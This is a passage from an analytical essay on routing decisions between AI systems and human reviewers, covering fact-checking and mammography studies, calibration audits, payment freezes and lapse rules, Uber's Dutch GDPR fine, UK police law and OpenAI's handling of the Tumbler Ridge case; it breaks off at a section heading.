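The same method can estimate what happens when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran 5,000 of the statements through GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, and combined its assessments with the V they had measured two years earlier.

| Model | AI alone | People decide every case with its help | Selective routing | Share sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
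| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, giving people the final word on everything was slightly better than leaving them out. With Sol and web search, it is more than three points worse. Under the best policy, people still judge about one statement in seven, but this improves the total by less than half a point because most of those statements lie near the edge of the interval, where people and the AI are almost equally good.

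No participant worked with Sol, so every figure in the table that involves people is a prediction. These predictions assume that people would respond to a 60% from Sol as they did to a 60% from GPT-4o. I suspect the figures for people are too generous, because participants in 2024 could get information from the web that GPT-4o could not. If Sol is still uncertain about a statement after a web search, a person who runs the same search may well be uncertain too. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the assumption typically fails when people and the AI draw on the same evidence.

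The answer key is also flawed. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key, and the key was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and some of the statements that seem to need human review may only need a corrected answer key.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested people alongside an AI that was more accurate than they were. Both an AI with a search engine and groups of paid raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' was 71.3%. Sending the raters only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

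Help from the AI made a difference here, unlike in the fact-checking experiment. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its verdict, brought the total to 91.3%. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Perhaps people learn little from a bare probability when the AI can't settle a case, but can use a relevant document to judge it themselves.

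### When a combination beats both

These results help explain a discouraging finding from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

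When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

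This is weaker evidence against dividing the work than it looks. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output, so the person had to decide each time whether to rely on it. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments, that could easily be chance.

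In a later review, *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the labour, but this finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

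Combining two parties' judgments can only help if they make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to quantify how different the mistakes must be. They use the correlation between the two parties' errors, which is 1 if they always fail on the same cases and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Above some critical correlation, they argue, no rule that combines answers and confidence scores, including learned deferral, can beat the better party. In their example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably can't do better together than alone if their errors correlate at 0.80, but can at 0.40. The theorem doesn't cover discussion that produces a new answer.

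The direction is right, but I would not compute a staffing plan from it. The simple formula, in which the critical correlation roughly equals the partners' accuracy, holds only when both are barely better than chance. According to the paper, near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, the opposite of what the simple formula would suggest. A bank would learn more from a few hundred cases that its detector and analysts have judged separately.

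Amin and colleagues add that AI advice can be harmful when the AI and the person use some of the same evidence. A doctor who has read a test result and then hears from an AI that used the same result may count it twice. In their model, a weak AI whose evidence overlaps moderately with a person's own leaves that person worse off than no AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of routing in this section is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the trial, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. It scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% went to one, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance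 in breast screening* reports.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
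| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of showing that the new method was not appreciably worse, but it did not show a reduction in these cancers. The gain in sensitivity is better supported. Readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

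The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from routing. A radiologist still read every scan, and Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study does not support replacing staff.

Another trial went further and had no radiologist read the low-risk scans. Radiologists read about a third of all scans, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. France's Institut national du cancer reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and workload fell by 63.6%, but the programme called back 14.8% more women for further tests, an increase too large to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. Only later follow-up can reveal cancers in the unread scans.

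### What breaks routing

All of these rules need scores that match the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Recalibrating the scores is a more basic fix. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. The bank could do the same with past payments, but it should check the new scores separately for different kinds of customer, because a score can be right on average and wrong for people who have just moved to the country.

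Calibration also goes out of date. If fraud becomes twice as common and nothing else changes, a payment that the detector scores at 0.7% now has a real fraud probability of about 1.4%. The bank that reviews payments between 1% and 80% should send this one to an analyst, but because the old score is below 1%, the payment is approved without review.

Reviewers' performance also changes over time. As raters in the Google DeepMind study improved with practice, the evidence that had helped them stopped helping, and more directive kinds of help made them perform worse. An institution that measures its staff's accuracy only once will eventually route cases using outdated measurements.

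Cases that the detector gets wrong with high confidence are a harder problem, because a routing rule based on confidence won't send them to a person. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their AI made about 236 errors. Roughly 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were among sentences on which the AI was confident, so no person would have reviewed them under that policy.

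Staffing also limits how many cases people can review. In the earlier example, a good detector produced 10,940 flags from a million transfers, most of them false because fraud is rare. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 2,735 hours. The bank's 45 analysts, working seven and a half hours a day, would need about eight days. If managers wanted the queue cleared in one day, each flag would get less than two minutes, and any accuracy the bank had measured for 15-minute reviews would no longer apply.

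It would be better to review fewer cases properly, starting with those where review prevents the most harm per minute. Suppose a mistake costs the full amount of a payment. Reviewing a £4,000 transfer cuts the chance of a mistake from 30% to 10%, which saves £800 on average. Reviewing a £200 transfer cuts it from 50% to 10%, which saves £80. If both reviews take the same time, the analyst should take the larger transfer first, even though the detector is more likely to be wrong about the smaller one.

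Managers can also have people review only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, had a language model assess all ten, and used human assessments only for the aspects where they mattered most. On about 3,400 conference papers, this method predicted the final scores about as well as full human review while using 20–30% of the human input. An analyst might similarly make only the phone call and let the software review the account history.

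### Checking the cases nobody saw

The only direct way to find confident errors is to have people check a random sample of automated cases. If 1% of the cases were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So if the bank checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

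If a clean sample is consistent with fraud in up to one per cent of unflagged transfers, about 9,890 of the 989,060 transfers left unflagged in the example could be fraudulent.

| Random checks, no errors found | Error rate is below about | Missed frauds could be as many as | Staff time at 15 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 9,800 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 750 hours |
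| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 7,500 hours |

The detector in the example missed 50 frauds, and a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them only about 1.5% of the time. Small random audits are good at revealing serious failures, such as the detector not recognising a new kind of fraud at all, but poor at measuring rare errors.

The bank can learn more from the same hours of review by sampling unevenly. It might check one in 100 of the payments just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest, then weight each error by the number of payments it represents. Part of the sample should stay random, because the bank doesn't know where the software's confident errors are. If the software also refuses some payments without review, the bank needs to sample those separately.

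Auditors should reach their judgment before they see the score, since reviewers who see it first tend to go along with it. They also need a way to find out which judgments were correct, and often the best way is to wait. In the Swedish trial, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, revealed cases that both the software and the radiologists had missed. A welfare office depends on random checks far more than a bank does, because most customers who lose money tell their bank, while people wrongly turned away may never contact the welfare office again.

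## What the system may do before a person has looked

Many institutions act provisionally, as the bank does with its freeze, while a flagged case waits for a person to review it. Ride-hailing platforms suspend drivers, social networks hide posts and stock exchanges halt trading.

The harm these steps do depends heavily on how long it takes for a person to review them. A 40-minute freeze and a three-week freeze begin in the same way, but the customer in the earlier example could lose her flat during the longer one.

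### What keeps a response provisional

A reviewer must be able to undo any step the system takes before review, and undoing it should put the person back roughly where they were. A social network can restore a post it has hidden, but if the post announced a march on Saturday, restoring it on Monday is useless. A ride-hailing platform can reactivate a driver's account in a moment, but the driver may already have lost a week of fares. In cases like these, the step is reversible only if the institution also pays for what the person lost.

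The step should also cover as little as possible, as when the bank freezes one payment instead of the whole account. An even milder step is often enough. A bank can delay payments to new recipients while letting regular ones through, and a platform can withhold a disputed fare while the driver keeps working.

People need to know about the step because they can often show that it is a mistake. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2023 0078* (2023), a binding ruling from the Dutch complaints body for financial services, concerned a Rabobank customer. The bank had stopped a payment and blocked the customer's account because it suspected the customer was the victim of WhatsApp fraud, but it did not contact the customer on its own initiative. Kifid upheld the complaint about the lack of timely contact but dismissed the customer's claim. Banks sometimes stay silent to avoid tipping off a criminal, but that is a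 weak reason when the bank believes the account holder is the victim.

The institution also needs a deadline for the review and a rule for what happens if staff miss it. Under an automatic lapse, the step ends at the deadline unless a person has looked at the case and renewed it. Without a lapse, a payment that staff forget stays frozen indefinitely, and the automated freeze becomes, in effect, the final decision.

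### When acting first is worthwhile

Suppose a flag is right with probability p. If it is right, acting at once prevents a loss S. If it is wrong, an innocent person bears an hourly cost c for the D hours until the review, plus a fixed cost K for things like a late fee or an embarrassing scene at a till. Acting first is worthwhile when

p × S > (1 − p) × (c × D + K).

This is Elkan's comparison of the two kinds of error again, except that the cost of a false positive now grows with the wait.

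In the earlier example, about 9% of the bank's flags were right, so p is 0.09. Suppose S is £2,000, c is £5 an hour and K is £30 (all invented). Freezing a payment then prevents an expected loss of 0.09 × £2,000, or £180. If a review takes 4 hours, the expected harm to innocent customers is 0.91 × (£20 + £30), or £45.50, so the freeze is worthwhile. If it takes 14 days, or 336 hours, the expected harm is 0.91 × (£1,680 + £30), or about £1,556, and the bank should let the payment go. The expected harm equals the prevented loss when the review takes about 34 hours.

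Under the rule, the bank should freeze a payment when the probability of fraud is at least (c × D + K) / (S + c × D + K).

| Time until review | Expected harm to innocent customers, per freeze | Freeze if the chance of fraud exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes | £30 | 1.6% |
| 4 hours | £46 | 2.4% |
| 24 hours | £137 | 7.0% |
| 3 days | £355 | 16.3% |
| 14 days | £1,556 | 46.1% |

So if the queue grows from four hours to three days, the bank should raise its threshold for freezing payments almost sevenfold. This is easy to overlook because data scientists are usually responsible for the threshold and operations managers for the queue.

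The 34-hour figure is based on the assumptions that reviewers confirm every real fraud, that delay harms every innocent customer equally, and that the only alternative to a freeze is doing nothing. Relaxing any one of these assumptions shortens the wait that the bank can justify.

| Assumption | Longest worthwhile wait |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 34 hours |
| Reviewers release one real fraud in five by mistake | 26 hours |
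| One innocent customer in 100 loses £5,000 because the payment is late | 24 hours |
| A text message asking for confirmation would have stopped half the frauds at almost no cost | 14 hours |

Staffing matters more than any of these. The bank's 45 analysts need about eight days to review the 10,940 flags in the earlier example. If the software froze all those payments on the first morning, the analysts would reach about 2,700 of them within 34 hours. The other three-quarters would wait too long to be worth freezing. The bank would do better to freeze only the payments with the largest expected loss and send the other customers a warning or a request to confirm.

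One objection is that the rule adds together losses that fall on different people. If the bank has to refund fraud victims, a freeze saves the bank money, while the wait harms innocent customers. Managers then have an incentive to freeze too often and review too slowly. Paying wrongly frozen customers £30 plus £5 an hour would correct this, because the bank would then bear both losses.

### Why the lapse should be automatic

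A bank could follow the rule at every moment and still hold a payment for weeks. Suppose the 34 hours have passed and a manager expects an analyst to reach the case in another four. The manager can't undo the harm already done, so only future harm affects the decision. Holding the payment for four more hours adds an expected £18 of harm, while releasing it adds an expected loss of £180, so the manager keeps it frozen. If the analyst is still busy four hours later, the same calculation gives the same answer. The bank can end up freezing the payment for two weeks, which it would never have chosen to do at the start.

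Choosing the lapse time in advance prevents this. The bank described earlier lets a freeze lapse after 24 hours, well within the 34-hour limit. Renewal has to require some work, though, because if a supervisor can renew 500 freezes with one click, the customers are no better off than if the freezes never lapsed.

However, when a freeze lapses, fraudulent payments go through along with honest ones. If 1,000 freezes lapse unreviewed and 9% of the payments are fraudulent, thieves get £180,000. A gang that knew the rule might try to flood the review queue so that freezes lapse. Still, those losses give the bank a reason to hire more analysts, whereas an open-ended freeze leaves customers to bear the effects of understaffing. Release is a poor default where a missed case could kill someone, so an unreviewed case of that kind could go automatically to a duty manager who must decide within the hour.

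### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use a provisional response with fixed triggers and durations. US exchange rules in use since 2013 stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed after 15 minutes.

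Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits near the close. If the market in a share stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Trading normally restarts with an auction, though the exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are too unbalanced.

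Markets suit this treatment unusually well. The trigger is a price that everyone can see, so the exchange does not have to estimate the probability that someone has done wrong. A halt accuses nobody and applies to every trader at once, and everyone learns of it immediately. In the terms of the rule above, D is a few minutes and both c and K are small for most people. (A trader who urgently needs to sell may disagree.)

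The pause is also useful without a reviewer, because it gives traders time to look for news, cancel faulty orders and submit new bids. Trading can restart without anyone deciding whether the fall was justified, so no backlog of cases builds up. A frozen payment, by contrast, needs a reviewer because waiting alone will not show whether the recipient is a thief.

Even so, badly chosen triggers can cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Prices fell through both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that, because the limits were so close together, investors rushed to sell before the second one closed the market.

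Publishing exact triggers would be even riskier for a bank. If everyone knew that it froze transfers of £2,000 or more, fraudsters would send £1,999. The bank can keep its triggers secret and still publish how long a freeze lasts and how a customer can end it.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. According to the AP, it also removed drivers permanently if their ratings stayed low.

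The signs of fraud could be fairly minor. Reuters saw the decision, dated 17 August. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples: Uber's systems might classify a driver as having taken needless detours to raise the fare, or as having accepted trips without intending to complete them.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and additions to it in 2021. The case went to the Dutch regulator, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), by the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, which helped the drivers obtain their data, traces the dispute to a 2019 complaint.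 The same group of drivers had already prompted fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States.

#### The authority's reasoning

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. The dispute therefore depended on whether a person took part in the suspensions and whether the suspensions seriously affected drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for both suspected fraud and low ratings. Drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money through Uber, so even a temporary suspension had a serious effect.

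"These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, in a statement quoted by the trade publication PPC Land. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It accepts that Uber has since stopped both violations.

#### Uber's defence

Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company called the policies "historic" and said that it had discontinued them years ago, that it offers human reviews, and that drivers can appeal.

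Uber and the drivers' supporters disagree about whether drivers could appeal at the time. PersonalData.IO found that Uber deactivated drivers without warning or any chance to appeal. Paganini (2026) observes in *When the Algorithm Fires You* that the court will have to establish whether Uber's safeguards existed during the years in question or came later.

Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and PPC Land notes that the AP has not published a count of the drivers affected across Europe. The figure also weakens any practical case for automating these removals, because a single employee could easily review 126 cases a year, or about one every three days. Ratings build up over many trips, so Uber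 had time for that review before it deactivated anyone.

#### Whether suspending first was worthwhile

The case for suspending a driver over inflated fares is weaker than the case for freezing a transfer. A stolen £2,000 may be gone for good within seconds, while a dishonest driver takes small sums over many days, and Uber can refund the passengers. Suppose a dishonest driver takes €50 a day and an honest driver earns €120 a day (both figures invented). Each day of suspension either prevents a €50 loss or costs an honest driver €120. Ignoring fixed costs, suspension is justified only if the driver is at least 71% likely to be dishonest, however soon a person reviews the case. Withholding the disputed fares would protect passengers at much lower cost to the driver.

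Uber might have had much better evidence than this in some cases, or faced larger frauds. Either could justify a suspension on cost grounds, but would not answer the AP's objection that no person took part. A fast and accurate system could pass the cost test and still break the law. Uber's *Colorado deactivation policy* (2026) accepts that even temporary loss of access "can be disruptive" and promises prompt review through the app.

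Dutch courts had already examined what Uber counted as human involvement. In 2021, drivers challenged permanent deactivations for fraud, and Uber replied that specialist staff investigated each signal and that two of them had to agree. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). But Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in April 2023 the appeal court found Uber's human reviews to be "only a symbolic act". The 2026 fine also covers the temporary step before any review.

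#### The fine and the appeal

The maximum fine was 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion on Uber's 2025 figures. The AP imposed a little under half of that. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported no final judgment. Uber is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

The amount of the fine may well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines was annulled or under challenge. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group is also preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers. Compensation would matter more than the fine to a driver who lost a month's income, because the fine does not go to the drivers.

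### When British police software may decide first

Verdier wanted a person to look first, but British law allows police and other law-enforcement bodies to let software decide before a person looks. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added section 50C to the Data Protection Act 2018. It applies when software alone uses personal data to make a decision that has a serious adverse effect on someone. Normally the police must then tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene.

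They can skip all four safeguards if three conditions hold:

- skipping them is necessary for a reason on the Act's list;
- the police reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable";
- a person is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration.

The listed reasons are to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, to avoid harming the prevention or investigation of crime, and to protect public security, national security, or the rights and freedoms of others. As a further restriction, software alone may make decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as biometric data, only if the person has explicitly consented or another law requires or authorises the decision.

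There is a good argument for this exception. Suppose police software adds a car to a list of vehicles for officers to stop because its movements resemble those of a drug courier. If the police told the owner, a real courier would change cars. They might also lose the car if they waited for an officer to check the match. For an hour or two, it is reasonable to list the car without that check and without telling the owner.

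But the exception removes the requirement to give notice, and Section 50C contains no fixed deadline or automatic lapse. "Reasonably practicable" presumably depends partly on staffing, so a force with few reviewers could argue for a longer wait. In the bank's case, a wait of 14 days instead of 4 hours turned a worthwhile freeze into a harmful one.

Secrecy also makes delays in review harder to detect. A bank customer whose payment is stuck will soon phone to complain, but the car's owner may have no idea why officers keep stopping her. Only the force's own records or an outside inspector would then reveal that nobody had reviewed the match.

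Ministers can fix part of this by regulation. The Act lets them define what counts as meaningful human involvement in the reconsideration. They may also specify how and when the police must provide the four ordinary safeguards, but that power does not appear to cover a deadline for the reconsideration. A police force could still set its own deadline, for example by having its software remove the car from the list after 24 hours unless an officer had checked the match and renewed the entry.

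## How a case reaches someone with the power to act

A freeze or suspension only gives people more time to act. Someone with the right power still has to learn about the case, and that person often works for a different organisation. For instance, the customer's bank may need the bank that holds the receiving account to block the money there.

### The parts of an escalation procedure

Suppose the two banks have agreed on how one will alert the other. A workable agreement would settle at least seven things. (The details are invented.)

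| Part | What it settles | Between the two banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | When to pass a case on | Five unrelated first-time payers in a week, or an analyst's own suspicion |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The other bank's fraud desk, which has staff day and night |
| Evidence | What the recipient sees | The payments, notes of the call with the customer, and a list of what nobody has checked |
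| Deadline | How soon the recipient must answer | 30 minutes |
| Power | What the recipient can do | Block the money in the account |
| Record | What both sides write down | Who recommended what, who decided, when and why |
| No answer | What happens after the deadline | The analyst's manager phones the other bank's duty manager, then the police |

The trigger includes the analyst's suspicion because a customer may mention on the phone that a "police officer" told her to make the payment, which the analyst could not learn by counting payers.

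Institutions can easily neglect to record the cases that staff considered escalating but kept. Staff document the cases they escalate because the recipient needs the file, but they have less reason to document the others. If the bank later loosens its trigger, it will want to reopen the kept cases and will need a list of them.

A case can also get stuck inside the organisation. Many employers require a manager's permission before staff contact anyone outside. This prevents careless disclosures, but the manager has usually read less of the file than the person asking. If the manager refuses, the intended recipient never learns that there was a case. Requiring a written reason for each refusal, and letting staff ask a second manager, would make bad refusals easier to catch.

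### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT account in which Jesse Van Rootselaar had described gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. The company's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral (O'Leary, 2026).

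The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff debated at the time whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). People now suing the company claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities, McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The government of British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected the review team's advice. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that nobody has proved these allegations in court.

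Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

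### OpenAI's new referral rules

O'Leary wrote her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI. She said the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

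The letter also disclosed the second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public, even though it had software for recognising banned users who return. O'Leary promised to improve that software, periodically reassess the thresholds in the company's violence detectors, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

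OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the whole sequence. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

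That description covers fairly well what triggers a referral and who receives it. It doesn't include a deadline for referrals, the person or team that makes the final decision, a way for a reviewer to challenge a refusal to refer, or what OpenAI does if the police don't respond. The company may have internal rules on all of this, but outsiders cannot check them. The people a user might hurt don't know about a decision not to refer, so they cannot appeal it the way a user can appeal a ban.

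### Lawsuits, an inquest and a bill

Canadian police sought orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies after the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In March, the province's chief coroner announced an inquest that will consider, among other things, how online platforms, AI companies and police share information (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). Premier David Eby said the inquest's timing will depend on the police investigation and any prosecutions (West Coast Now, *Coroner's Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*, 2026). The government could still call a wider public inquiry afterwards, and the opposition wants one (CFJC Today, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*).

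The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Most of the litigation is in California. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in early September, which Eby blamed on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month. By November, victims' families, the school district and others had filed 41 suits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them all.

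The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with AI as free speech. Stacey's comparison has some force, since OpenAI's reviewers had read alarming private messages from an identifiable person. But a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI doesn't know most of its hundreds of millions of users.

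No court has yet decided that question. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December, Judge Corley ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep them sealed. The logs should help outsiders judge what the reviewers saw.

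Parliament is considering a more general answer in Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June. The bill's full title, given in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), refers to a Digital Safety Act and a new Digital Safety Commission. The bill would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would establish crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada cautions that the bill's effectiveness depends on details still to come. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

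### Where the procedure may have failed

The violence detector flagged Van Rootselaar's first account about eight months before the shooting, and people read what she had written. OpenAI says its software for catching returning users failed to catch her second account. How much that failure mattered depends on what she wrote in the second account and whether a reviewer would have found it more alarming than what she wrote in the first.

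The strongest evidence of a fault concerns the referral criterion. OpenAI has said it would now refer the same account, so it believes the old criterion held back something the police should have seen. This doesn't prove that the old criterion was unreasonable in June 2025. O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the killings, when it would have been very hard for her to say anything else.

It is less clear whether the wrong people made the decision. If the allegations are true, the employees closest to the evidence thought the threat was credible and someone more senior overruled them. But the senior person may have applied the written criterion correctly. In that case, leaving the decision to those employees would have helped only if they had been free to depart from the criterion.

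There is also good reason to suspect that OpenAI failed to follow up on earlier cases. According to O'Leary, the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work probably preceded the shooting. OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, but O'Leary mentions no such check. It would have required only a list of past refusals and some staff time. The ban did not alert anyone outside the company, and Van Rootselaar got around it by opening another account.

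Hindsight makes all of these faults look more obvious than they were. Suppose that 10,000 accounts a year contain conversations as alarming as hers, and that two of their owners go on to kill someone (both figures are invented). A reviewer reading one of these conversations should put the chance of a killing at 1 in 5,000. After a shooting, everyone reads the conversation knowing that its author killed someone. The real proportion may be very different. To estimate it, outsiders would need to know how many similar users OpenAI banned who never hurt anyone, a number O'Leary's letter doesn't include.

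British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police already knew of the attacker. According to TechCrunch, they had been to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently built a game that simulated a mass shooting. The Conservative Party of BC, the province's opposition, asks why someone returned firearms to the home and why she left psychiatric care. The police could therefore have connected a report from OpenAI with an address and a history of trouble, which would have made it more useful than a typical tip. But the authorities already had several warning signs and did not prevent the attack.

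### The case against a lower threshold

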